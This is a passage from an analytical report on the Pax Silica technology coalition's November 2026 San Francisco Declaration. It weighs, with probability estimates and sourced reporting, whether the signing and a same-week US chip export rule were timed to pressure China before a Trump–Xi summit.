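From the launch of Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to the Shenzhen talks is 342 days. Trump and Xi met three times in that period. If each meeting has a window of four days before it, the windows cover 12 days, or about 3.5 percent of the total. A single signing dropped at random into the period would have that chance of landing in a window. With *n* signings, the chance that at least one does so is

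$$1-\left(1-\frac{12}{342}\right)^n$$

For ten signings this comes to 30 percent, which is closer to the chance that reporters would have had a coincidence of this kind to write about at some point in the year. The first figure is the chance for one particular signing, picked in advance.

The actual count is a little above ten. Governments joined one at a time or in small groups. The number of days from each joining to the next Trump–Xi meeting was as follows, with the May meeting dated to the 13th, when Trump's visit began.

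| Date | Who signed | Days to the next meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Seven governments at the launch | 152 |
| 13 and 14 January 2026 | Qatar; the United Arab Emirates | 120 and 119 |
| 20 February | India | 82 |
| 17 March | Sweden | 57 |
| 16 and 17 April | Finland; the Philippines | 27 and 26 |
| 6 May | Norway | 7 |
| 23 to 26 June | The European Union, Germany and others; 35 countries on the AI Opportunity Statement | About 90 |
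| 31 July | Italy | 55 |
| 15 November | Ten governments on the San Francisco Declaration | 4 |

The June dates are uncertain. The European Commission published its notice on 25 June. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau announced Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands as new signatories that day. The 35 countries also signed the AI Opportunity Statement that day, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Other lists put some of the accessions two days earlier or a day later. If June counts as one occasion, there are eleven signings and a 32 percent chance of at least one accidental hit. If it counts as three separate dates, there are thirteen signings and the chance is 37 percent.

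None of the earlier Pax Silica signings came within four days of a US–China meeting. The closest was Norway's, a week before Trump reached China in May, and it is hard to see a single Nordic accession as a message to Xi. The dates don't show a habit of holding signings before meetings with China, though they don't rule out a single deliberate case.

The result depends heavily on two choices, the first of which is the width of the window. Four days is the gap that occurred, and picking it after the fact makes the coincidence look rarer than it was. Reporters would presumably also have written "ahead of the summit" about a signing six or seven days before it. With seven-day windows, the chance for eleven signings rises to 50 percent.

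The other choice is what to count as a signing. Someone who doubts that the timing was a coincidence can fairly object that few newspapers would have treated one country's accession as a move against China. Only the launch, the June summit and the San Francisco ceremony brought many governments together to sign. With those three events and four-day windows, the chance that at least one event would fall within a window by accident is about 10 percent.

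All of these figures assume that every day is equally likely, but diplomats avoid holidays and elections and cluster their meetings in the same few weeks of autumn. If Helberg's office had wanted a weekend between the midterms and Thanksgiving for reasons unconnected with China, it would have had three to choose from, one of them within four days of the Shenzhen talks. The chance of this signing alone falling that close to the talks by accident would then be one in three, about ten times the figure for a date chosen at random.

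The difference is large enough to decide the question. A reader might start with a 20 percent estimate that Washington timed the signing for the summit, and think that a timed signing would fall in the window 90 percent of the time. Both numbers are invented. If an untimed signing would fall there 3.5 percent of the time, the four-day gap should raise the reader's estimate to about 87 percent. If an untimed signing would fall there a third of the time, the estimate should rise only to 40 percent. Two people who agree on every date can therefore disagree widely about whether the signing was timed, depending on how free they think the organisers were to choose another week.

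Governments often avoid irritating announcements close to summits that they want to go well. No government is known to have signed a Pax Silica text between 31 July and 15 November, a period that includes Xi's visit to Washington and the trade talks before it. The August holidays may explain part of the gap, and most of the willing governments had already joined by then. But if officials had been holding signings back for the September visit, allowing one four days before the Shenzhen summit was a change of practice, and the chance that the timing was accidental falls below one in three. If the invitations went out before 24 September, an accident becomes more likely, because Helberg would have chosen his weekend before the two leaders had confirmed their dates.

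## What the declaration says and what it commits its signers to

If Washington chose the date to put pressure on Beijing, the text its partners signed should contain something Beijing would object to. The fullest account of the text is a report by the Indian news agency ANI, which Times of Oman carried. The ten governments defined what they want to protect and proposed five working groups. Much of the rest repeats the founding declaration.

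### Two kinds of asset

The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying two kinds of asset, "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure".

A technology counts as sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give them a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or put national and economic security at risk. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, components, manufacturing capabilities and knowledge. A machine for printing chips would qualify, and so could the design files for a processor, a purified chemical used in chipmaking or an engineer's know-how.

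The possibility of any one of these harms is enough. The last is nearly circular, since it makes a technology sensitive for security if losing it would endanger security. A government could cite this definition to restrict almost any advanced product, or avoid restricting its own exports by arguing that they don't meet it. For example, South Korean companies make memory chips in China, and Washington could argue under this definition that the equipment in those factories gives Beijing undue leverage, while Seoul could use the same definition to disagree.

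Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and essential services. ANI's list includes ports, terminals, transport and energy networks, communications, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A system qualifies if its disruption, degradation or hostile control, or a leak of the data it carries, could seriously harm the signatories' economies or essential services. A container terminal that handles chipmaking equipment would probably qualify. The software that schedules its cranes might too, because an intruder could learn from it who is shipping what to whom. This category has less to do with China than the one for technologies, because a storm or a strike can disrupt a port as thoroughly as an enemy can.

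Both definitions are mainly about protecting what the signatories already have. They suit chips but apply poorly to minerals, because China leads the world in refining rare earths and has no need to steal the technology. The signatories addressed their own weakness in minerals in a separate, more general passage on reducing excessive dependencies through diversified and trusted supply chains. This is some evidence against Seo's suggestion in the Herald Business report that Washington wanted leverage over minerals before the Shenzhen summit. A text written for that purpose would probably have had more detail on minerals than on theft.

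### Five working groups

The working groups are meant to turn these definitions into cooperation. Their names below come from ANI's report, and their descriptions draw on Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) and earlier Pax Silica texts.

- **Pro-innovation policy frameworks:** rules that encourage companies to develop AI. The AI Opportunity Statement of June covered similar ground. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes that statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.
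- **Adoption of super intelligence across key economic sectors:** getting AI into use in industries that the governments consider strategic.
- **Supply chain cooperation across the technology stack:** coordination at every level of production, from minerals and energy to chips and finished AI models.
- **Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs:** secure places for investment and supply, on Radar Digital's reading. In law, a "safe harbour" usually means a rule that shields a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions, and the group might deal with that as well.
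- **Security and resilience:** protecting technologies from theft and infrastructure from disruption.

Only the last group is an obvious place to plan joint restrictions on China, though the supply chain group and the hubs group could contribute. The first two groups could do all their work without discussing China. They would appeal to governments that want to sell or use more AI, but a coalition whose main purpose was to confront Beijing would hardly need them.

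The groups were still a proposal when the ten governments signed, and Park reported the next day that the signatories would form them.

### How the text points at China

The declaration does not name China (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026), but several of its phrases have been used in past disputes with Beijing.

Western governments use the term "economic coercion" when a country uses trade to punish another for a political decision. China restricted imports of Australian barley and wine from 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. It also put pressure on South Korean businesses when the country agreed to host an American missile-defence system. The term could also describe American conduct, and Indian exporters might think first of the 50 percent American tariff they faced in August 2025.

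"Non-market policies and practices" is a more specific phrase. American, European and Japanese trade ministers have used versions of it since 2017 to complain about state subsidies and the overproduction that follows. They usually don't name a country, but diplomats understand the phrase to mean mostly China.

"Illicit transfer" covers the smuggling of restricted chips and the theft of designs. "Hostile actors", the vaguest of the four terms, could mean Russia, North Korea's hackers or, for Israel and the Gulf signatories, Iran.

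China is the only large economy that plausibly fits all of these phrases, which supports the claim that the declaration is aimed at Chinese practices. Each phrase on its own could also refer to another target. Russia is hostile to several of the signatories but supplies little that AI depends on, and North Korea steals technology but does not flood foreign markets with subsidised goods.

Because the declaration does not name China, it gives less support to the claim that Washington was sending Beijing a message. Naming China would have annoyed Beijing more, which would have made the declaration a more credible signal. Leaving the name out let each government tell Chinese diplomats that it had someone else in mind. This may have been unavoidable, since some partners might have refused to sign a text that named China. Either way, the omission made signing easier for a government that wanted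 a deal in Shenzhen.

### What had changed since the founding declaration

The Lithuanian government has published the full text of the founding declaration, the *Pax Silica Declaration*. Near the end, the signatories say they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies that protect "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence, or control". The San Francisco Declaration largely expands on this sentence, taking "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" as its two categories and defining each.

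| Subject | Founding declaration, December 2025 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and national security | An intention to strengthen cooperation on both | Economic security is fundamental to national security | Firmer |
| Sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure | Both terms appear, without definitions | Definitions and a harm test for each | New |
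| Enforcement of national policies | Cooperation is important | Enforcement should be stronger | Firmer |
| Hostile actors | Absent | Part of the test for sensitive technologies | New |
| Economic coercion | Absent | A problem to address | New |
| Non-market practices | A problem to address, with overcapacity and dumping as examples | A problem to address | Repeated |
| Dependence on suppliers | Reduce excessive dependencies | Reduce excessive dependencies | Repeated |
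| Access to technology | Partners should have access to the full range | Access should benefit all sides | Repeated, roughly |
| Private investment and fair competition | Protect both | Protect both | Repeated |
| Working groups | Absent | Five proposed | New |
| Name for the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence | New |

The tone is also more martial than that of the founding declaration, which ends with the hope of "a more prosperous future". In San Francisco the governments called themselves "aligned partners" acting "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples". "Independence" is a striking word in a document about supply chains, because it implies that someone might take that independence away.

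Even so, American officials had already said most of what is new in the text in speeches. When India joined Pax Silica in February, Helberg said that the signatories were rejecting "blackmail" and that "economic security is national security", according to Lokmat Times. In June a senior American diplomat said that advanced chips, AI infrastructure and other critical technologies must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). A Chinese official who had followed these speeches would have found little in the declaration to change their view of American intentions.

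### Why the text says "super intelligence"

In most writing on the subject, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. The San Francisco Declaration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the whole technology. Its references to ports and energy networks make clear that this includes today's supply chains as well as those of some future machine.

The White House said in September that Xi had also agreed to use the term, CBS News reported. If so, Washington's partners signed a text that is directed at Chinese practices but uses a term Trump and Xi share, which makes it harder to call the declaration anti-Chinese.

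House style is one possible explanation for the choice of words. In June the State Department was collecting signatures for an AI Opportunity Statement, and by November it was writing about SI. If American officials were told to use the president's preferred term, the change may have had nothing to do with China.

The word "superintelligence" may also have been a courtesy, meant to hint that the declaration did not cancel what the two leaders had agreed. That would have been odd, because Beijing had left the word out of its own account. Or the drafters may have chosen it because keeping superintelligence away from hostile actors sounds more urgent than protecting a supply chain for chatbots and data centres. Washington may also have wanted its partners to adopt the American term so that it would spread.

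No public evidence shows which of these readings is right. House style requires the fewest assumptions, because nobody would have had to make a decision about this text in particular. Earlier drafts would help settle the question. If they used "AI" until late September and only that word then changed, the term would not be evidence of the declaration's purpose. The wording suggests that somebody revised the text after June, but it can't show when the negotiations began, because replacing a word takes minutes.

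### What the pledges require

None of the ten governments took on a legal duty by signing. Radar Digital calls the declaration political cooperation and reports that it creates no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Any specific measure will depend on later decisions by the participants. Radar Digital is a small site and cites no lawyer, but the Shanghai outlet Guancha reached a similar conclusion about export limits. The wording also fits this reading, because the signatories "affirm" and "recognise" instead of using "shall", the word governments usually choose when they mean to bind themselves.

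A pledge could still commit a government to something if it came with funding or if someone could punish the government for ignoring it. The table sorts the main pledges by whether they are binding, funded or enforceable.

| Pledge | Status | What might show that a government was ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify sensitive assets by the common framework | None of these | Very little, since each government applies the tests itself |
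| Protect those assets together | None of these | A refusal to share information, which outsiders might never hear about |
| Enforce national protective policies more strongly | Enforceable only at home, under existing laws | Fewer inspections or prosecutions |
| Reduce excessive dependencies | None of these, though an earlier fund may help | Import figures over several years |
| Address economic coercion and non-market practices | None of these | Silence the next time a partner comes under pressure |
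| Give partners access to new technologies | None of these | Refusals of export licences |
| Set up five working groups | None of these | No meetings |

The pledge on enforcement comes closest to having force, because the national laws behind it are binding. But it requires little, since it sets no minimum level of enforcement and leaves policy to each government. The US government had just renewed its suspension of the affiliates rule, and it kept the suspension in place after signing. This did not break the pledge, though on a strict reading it might count as a failure to enforce a policy that protects sensitive technology.

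The working groups are the easiest pledge to check, because the partners will know whether officials meet. But meetings take only a little of officials' time, and a government eager for a deal with Beijing could send people to them for years without restricting anything.

### The money behind Pax Silica

Washington has announced money for Pax Silica, which someone could cite as evidence that the declaration was a costly signal. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that covers federal agencies, traced the two main funding items through public records.

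On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund, which would support critical minerals, manufacturing and the infrastructure of the chip supply chain. The department said that it would work with Congress on the allocation, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would also contribute.

In the US, an announcement like this comes early in a long process. Congress has to appropriate the money before a department can legally spend it. The department then obligates the money by signing a grant or contract, and pays it out later. Bureaucracy Times could not determine from the records it examined how much of the $250 million had reached any of these stages.

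The other item is the Silicon Highway, an AI-assisted system for checking cargo that would start in Panama. The State Department invited applications for funding on 12 August. The system would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to verify that a shipment matches its papers. Software would estimate the risk of each sensitive shipment. Customs officers could then concentrate on suspicious cargo and let qualifying shipments through faster, although decisions would remain subject to national law.

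If it works, the Silicon Highway could do more against smuggling than any sentence in the declaration, because it could show inspectors when a chip shipment's papers don't match its route. It might also create new disputes. Bureaucracy Times asks how companies would correct the software's mistakes and what would happen to those that could not get trusted status.

The State Department described a commitment of up to $50 million for the Silicon Highway, covering both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. The public notice allowed up to three awards of up to $50 million each, but gave the estimated total funding as $0. The $0 figure may be a clerical error or a placeholder. Applications closed on 20 August, eight days after the announcement. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner, a signed award or the start of any work, though an award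 could exist without a public record.

Neither item can count as a burden that Washington took on by signing the declaration. The State Department announced the fund nearly eight months before the signing and opened the Panama competition three months before it, and nothing suggests that Washington would have dropped either project if the Founders Retreat had ended without a text.

The amounts are also small compared with what was at stake with China. In May Beijing promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, and the whole $250 million is about 1.5 percent of that. If the declaration had any downside for Washington, it was probably more the risk of souring the Shenzhen summit than the money.

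Congress could later make the coalition harder to abandon quietly. Bureaucracy Times points to an explanatory statement for the 2027 budget in which the Senate Appropriations Committee asks the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica and foreign AI supply chains. Senators would then have a document to hold officials to. But the statement is not a law, and the request concerns Pax Silica in general, with no special protection for what the ten governments signed in San Francisco.

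### How a non-binding text could lead to controls

The declaration can matter even though it is not legally binding. Most international cooperation on export controls rests on texts of this kind. The best-known example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has coordinated controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses since 1996. The arrangement is not a treaty and binds nobody, but its members agree on lists of items, and each member then controls those items under its own laws. Companies that break those laws can be prosecuted.

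The San Francisco signatories could follow the same route. The working group on security might start by comparing what each country already restricts, using the new definitions to decide what to compare. It would find gaps, such as a machine that needs an export licence in Japan but not in another member country. Governments could close those gaps one at a time through their own regulations, without signing anything stronger than the declaration.

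Washington has reasons to want a smaller group than the Wassenaar Arrangement for this purpose. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions. Six of the ten signatories belong to Wassenaar, but Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates do not. Singapore and the Emirates are large trading centres through which restricted chips could reach China, so closer cooperation with their customs services might matter more than another declaration of principle from Japan or Britain.

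The San Francisco Declaration has broad definitions and, according to Guancha, no common list, whereas Wassenaar has detailed lists with technical thresholds that an exporter can look up. The ten governments would need months at least to turn "significant military or intelligence advantages" into a specification for a particular chip or machine, and they would have to agree on how much trade with China to give up.

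*Pax Silica*, an analysis of the founding declaration by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the text should be read mainly as a signal to the rest of the world, because it introduced no new semiconductor policies. That may be its purpose, but a signal with no new policy behind it has little credibility. The San Francisco text goes a little further than the founding declaration, because its definitions and working groups would save time if the members later decided on joint controls. On the day of the signing, that gave Beijing more reason to watch the working groups than to change its position in Shenzhen.

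## Who in Washington was behind it, and the chip restrictions of the same week

The working groups can lead to joint controls only if someone with authority over American export controls wants them to. Jacob Helberg, who convened the Founders Retreat, lacks that authority. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, in consultation with the State Department and others. As Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, Helberg ranks below Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Rubio's deputies. His office handles economic diplomacy, and he can bring governments together and negotiate texts with them.

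Helberg was known as a critic of Beijing long before he took the job. He worked at Google on policy against disinformation and foreign interference, then wrote *The Wires of War* (2021), about the struggle between democracies and authoritarian governments, above all China's, to control the internet's software and hardware. He later sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and usually takes a hard line on China. He campaigned for the 2024 law that ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

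Helberg has kept to this theme in office. In an interview with Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026), he argued that China is pursuing a state-led approach to AI. In July he also defended brief American curbs on foreign access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, saying they helped keep infrastructure safe. His published remarks on the declaration in November do not mention China, so he may have been holding back because of the summit.

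A tough text from Helberg was no surprise, but Chinese officials could perhaps learn something about his superiors from their decision to let him go ahead with the signing in the week of a summit.

### What his superiors said

Neither Trump, Rubio nor the White House is known to have commented on the declaration before the Shenzhen summit, and no American official is known to have linked the two on the record. The State Department issued its press release under Rubio's authority, so he presumably approved of the project. But if Rubio had wanted to send Beijing a message from the top of the government, he could have announced the declaration himself.

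On Monday 16 November, the day after the signing, Trump spoke publicly about China and chips as he left for Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes him on a dispute between his Treasury and Commerce secretaries. He said that he understood both sides and that the United States was having "a very good relationship with China right now".

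Trump had never mentioned the declaration, so he could hardly lose face by abandoning it. This weakens the case that it tied Washington's hands, in Fearon's sense. The nine partners might still complain, but about a pledge from the State Department.

### The chip rule

The dispute that Trump was asked about concerned new restrictions on advanced AI chips, a much more forceful measure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released them that Monday as an interim final rule. Such a rule is legally binding once in force, but the agency invites comments afterwards and may revise it.

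The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close a gap in the older controls. Those restrict shipments of the best chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese AI developer could rent the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. Exporters now need a licence when they know chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant volumes of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide on applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

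Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert them. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. BIS adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. The rule also leaves chip factories fewer ways to show that the advanced chips they make for certain designers fall outside the controls.

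Part of the rule formally repeals a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration drew up in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced.

The sources disagree about when the restrictions took effect. ABC News reports that they did so immediately. However, the rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives 16 November as the filing date and 19 November as the date of publication and entry into force. The 19 November date is almost certainly right, which would mean the restrictions took effect on the day Trump met Xi. Three days between filing and publication is ordinary, so the timing may not have been planned.

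Data centres that already served Chinese companies got 90 days from that date to obtain a licence. The deadline therefore fell in mid-February 2027, more than a month after the trade truce was due to run out. This gave Beijing time to bargain over the rule before those companies lost access.

Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, gave China's reply on Tuesday 17 November. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that he accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, and that Beijing promised to take whatever countermeasures were necessary. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes him calling the curbs "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" that ran counter to the two countries' common understandings. Two days earlier,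 ten governments had promised in San Francisco to address economic coercion, and most readers took them to mean China's. Beijing's threat of countermeasures was open-ended, and China's Commerce Ministry, which licenses rare-earth exports, would probably have had to carry it out.

### Who wrote it

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Agencies seldom announce that others wrote their rules. The wording suggests that someone at Commerce wanted to shift the blame, or that someone elsewhere wanted the credit.

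The press release is dated 15 November, the day of the signing, but the filing and the news reports all date from the 16th. If the earlier date is correct, the rule was ready by the time the partners signed.

The background was a scandal at Nvidia. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a Megaspeed executive. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reports that American intelligence suspects the executive of being a Chinese agent.

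Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, described a meeting in the Oval Office on 5 November. Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted action against companies suspected of diverting chips. Only Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed it, warning that it "will start a trade war with China". Trump called Elon Musk, who sided with the majority, and then said, "Let's get it done." It was the third time that year he had approved such action, after May and August, and each time the Commerce Department had failed to follow through.

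A companion article, *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), reports that the Commerce Department had not added a single company to its Entity List, the main export blacklist, in more than a year. The article also gives reasons for caution about its sources. Bessent and Lutnick had been rivals since they both wanted to run the Treasury, and the Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at all. Most of the leaks seem to come from Lutnick's opponents. The Commerce and Justice departments responded in a joint statement on 16 November, reported by ABC News, that Commerce had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and that criminal prosecutors had since taken the lead.

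Bessent also described the split on the record. On 13 November he said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Asked about the delay, he replied that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Three days later, the Treasury and the National Security Council had taken over that role from Commerce.

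It is less clear that Trump approved this rule. The officials in the Oval Office were arguing about suspected smugglers, especially Megaspeed, and Caputo and Curi do not mention a rule on remote access. But the idea predated the scandal. By late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported that a small group in the administration was working on such a rule, and the House had passed a bill with the same aim.

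So the officials did not write the rule for the Shenzhen summit, which the two leaders had yet to confirm. The scandal best explains why the rule came out in November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Korea Times describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough, but also notes that Trump often makes or carries out threats over technology before meeting the Chinese.

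### Which act Beijing had more reason to heed

| | San Francisco Declaration | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible in Washington | Helberg's office at the State Department | Treasury and National Security Council, through the Commerce Department |
| Legal force | None | Binding from 19 November |
| Who pays | Almost nobody at once | Chip sellers, foreign data centres, Chinese AI companies |
| Easiest retreat | Let the working groups go quiet | Suspend the rule, or grant licences freely |

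Beijing had much more reason to heed the rule than the declaration, partly because Chinese companies that trained AI models in overseas data centres stood to lose computing power, whatever anyone concluded about American resolve. Radar Digital noted that the declaration brought no immediate trade restrictions.

The rule would also cost the United States more, because Nvidia and other chip companies would lose sales to data centres with Chinese customers. The Korea Times reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department waited to act. American cloud companies, however, are exempt from the requirement for the five named countries and might even win customers from local rivals. The administration would not bear Nvidia's losses itself, and may have been glad to be seen imposing them.

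Retaliation was the larger risk for the government. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, so they evidently expected the rule to have drawbacks. Nothing comparable is known about the declaration.

Lutnick's warning about a trade war was reasonable, given what had happened in autumn 2025. The Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule in late September, and ten days later Beijing announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. At Busan, a month after issuing the rule, Washington agreed to suspend it. The same episode weakens the new rule as a signal, because Chinese officials had seen Washington impose an export restriction shortly before a summit and then trade it away. They could hope for the same result in Shenzhen, or at least before January.

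The scandal further weakens the rule as evidence that Washington is firm. A government keen on a deal with China would normally avoid such a measure in the week of a summit, but it might feel forced to act after the head of the country's most valuable chip company resigned over ties to a suspected spy. The earlier formula for Beijing's beliefs shows how much this matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington is firm, and that 80 percent of firm governments would issue the rule. If only 20 percent of soft governments would issue it, the rule should raise Beijing's belief that Washington is firm from 50 to 80 percent. If the scandal would lead 60 percent of soft governments to issue it, that belief should rise only to 57 percent.

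Even so, the rule was a binding restriction, a change from what Beijing had been seeing. Washington had let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent tariff, and had left its export blacklist unchanged for a year. The declaration, by contrast, mostly repeated what Helberg and others had been saying since the previous December.

### One government or several

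Both acts are consistent with a coordinated US effort to build leverage before Trump met Xi. Washington lined up nine partners on the Sunday, restricted chips on the Monday, and on the Thursday had something to offer in exchange for rare earths. The signatories had just agreed that governments should enforce their protective policies more strongly, and within a day the United States was doing so. Bessent's role is the best evidence for this account. He led the trade talks with China, so the department that wrote the rule would also negotiate over it. Trump had also told his cabinet to get on with a crackdown two weeks before the summit.

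Rubio also connects the two acts. He was both secretary of state and national security adviser, so one of his organisations issued the declaration and the other ordered the release of the rule. The two acts could have been coordinated, or they could equally reflect one cabinet member with firm views on China acting in both roles.

The declaration and the BIS rule both use the term "super intelligence", but that is no sign that the same people worked on both. BIS explains in a footnote to the rule that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaces "artificial intelligence" with the new term, which supports the house-style explanation of the declaration's wording.

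Singapore's treatment is hard to reconcile with the view that the declaration was meant as leverage. Singapore signed on Sunday as a trusted partner, and on Monday Washington named it among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diverting chips to China. A planner who wanted to show Beijing a united coalition would surely have advised against that timing, or at least spaced the announcements out. The simplest explanation is that Helberg's office and the officials who wrote the chip rule were following separate timetables. The renewal of the affiliates suspension a week earlier fits either view, since the government may have combined a concession with a threat on purpose or its departments may have wanted different things.

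In the rival account, officials who were wary of China acted while the president sought friendlier relations. Trump's remarks on 16 November support it. He suggested, sympathetically, that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. That would be an odd thing to say on the day of the crackdown if the crackdown was his opening bid. On the day the rule took effect, he also joined Xi and Vladimir Putin in the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says that Beijing sees the chip curbs as a product of divisions in the administration. Her claim is an outsider's reading of Chinese thinking, but Chinese officials had good grounds for the view, which they could infer from the BIS press release.

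Trump's three approvals are hard to reconcile with this account. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, he was directly involved, and Lutnick, the official most worried about upsetting China, lost the argument in front of him. Bessent favored the restrictions, so the dispute was not simply between hawks at the State Department and dealmakers at the Treasury. Trump seems to have wanted both a crackdown on smuggling and a friendly summit, and to have left his cabinet to work out how to have both in one week.

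Which account is correct matters more for the declaration than for the rule, which binds exporters no matter who wanted it. If the US government planned the two together, the declaration was a signal from the government as a whole, and the rule gave it some of the credibility it lacked. Chinese officials who had dismissed the pledges on Sunday would have had reason to reconsider them on Monday. If the departments acted separately, the declaration was a signal from the State Department, and Beijing still had to guess whether the president would support it.

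The evidence leans towards the declaration being separate from the chip restrictions. Reporters have described the fight over chips in detail, including who telephoned whom, and none of them mentions the San Francisco text. It probably never became important enough for the cabinet to fight about. Chinese officials who wanted to know how firm the administration was could learn more from the leaks. In Jervis's terms, the leaks were closer to an index, because the officials who talked to Axios were trying to damage Lutnick rather than address Beijing. Chinese officials would have read about a cabinet almost united in favour of tighter controls, and a president who had agreed with it three times without making sure that anything happened.

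## Why the nine partners signed and others did not

Chinese officials could learn about Washington's resolve from the leaks and use the list of signatories to judge how many other governments would follow Washington. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The entire list matches the order in which governments had joined Pax Silica, so it may not show which governments were willing to stand up to China in the week of a summit.

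### The first ten of 25 members

| Joined | Members | Signed in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | All seven |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Both |
| February | India | Yes |
| March | Sweden | No |
| April | Finland, Philippines | Neither |
| May | Norway | No |
| June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | None |
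| July | Italy | No |

Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* lists the June names. They bring the total to 25, which is ITIF's figure for August.

Seniority decided who signed first. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose nine partners from the other 24 members, so the match between the signers and the longest-standing members is no accident. The list therefore contained little news for Beijing. The four treaty allies, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, would have surprised nobody. India and the Gulf states were more interesting, but they had been members since the winter.

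Israel's government also used the language of seniority. Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, called the signatories the "Pax Silica founding alliance", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). That stretches the word "founding", since India neither signed nor took part in December 2025. Somebody therefore chose which members counted as founders, and the cutoff falls just before Sweden, the first EU member to join. Seniority explains the list better than a wish to leave out the EU and its members, because eight of the 15 members that did not sign, including Norway and the Philippines, are outside the EU. Still, the Europeans had their own reasons to hold back.

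### The Europeans who were due to follow

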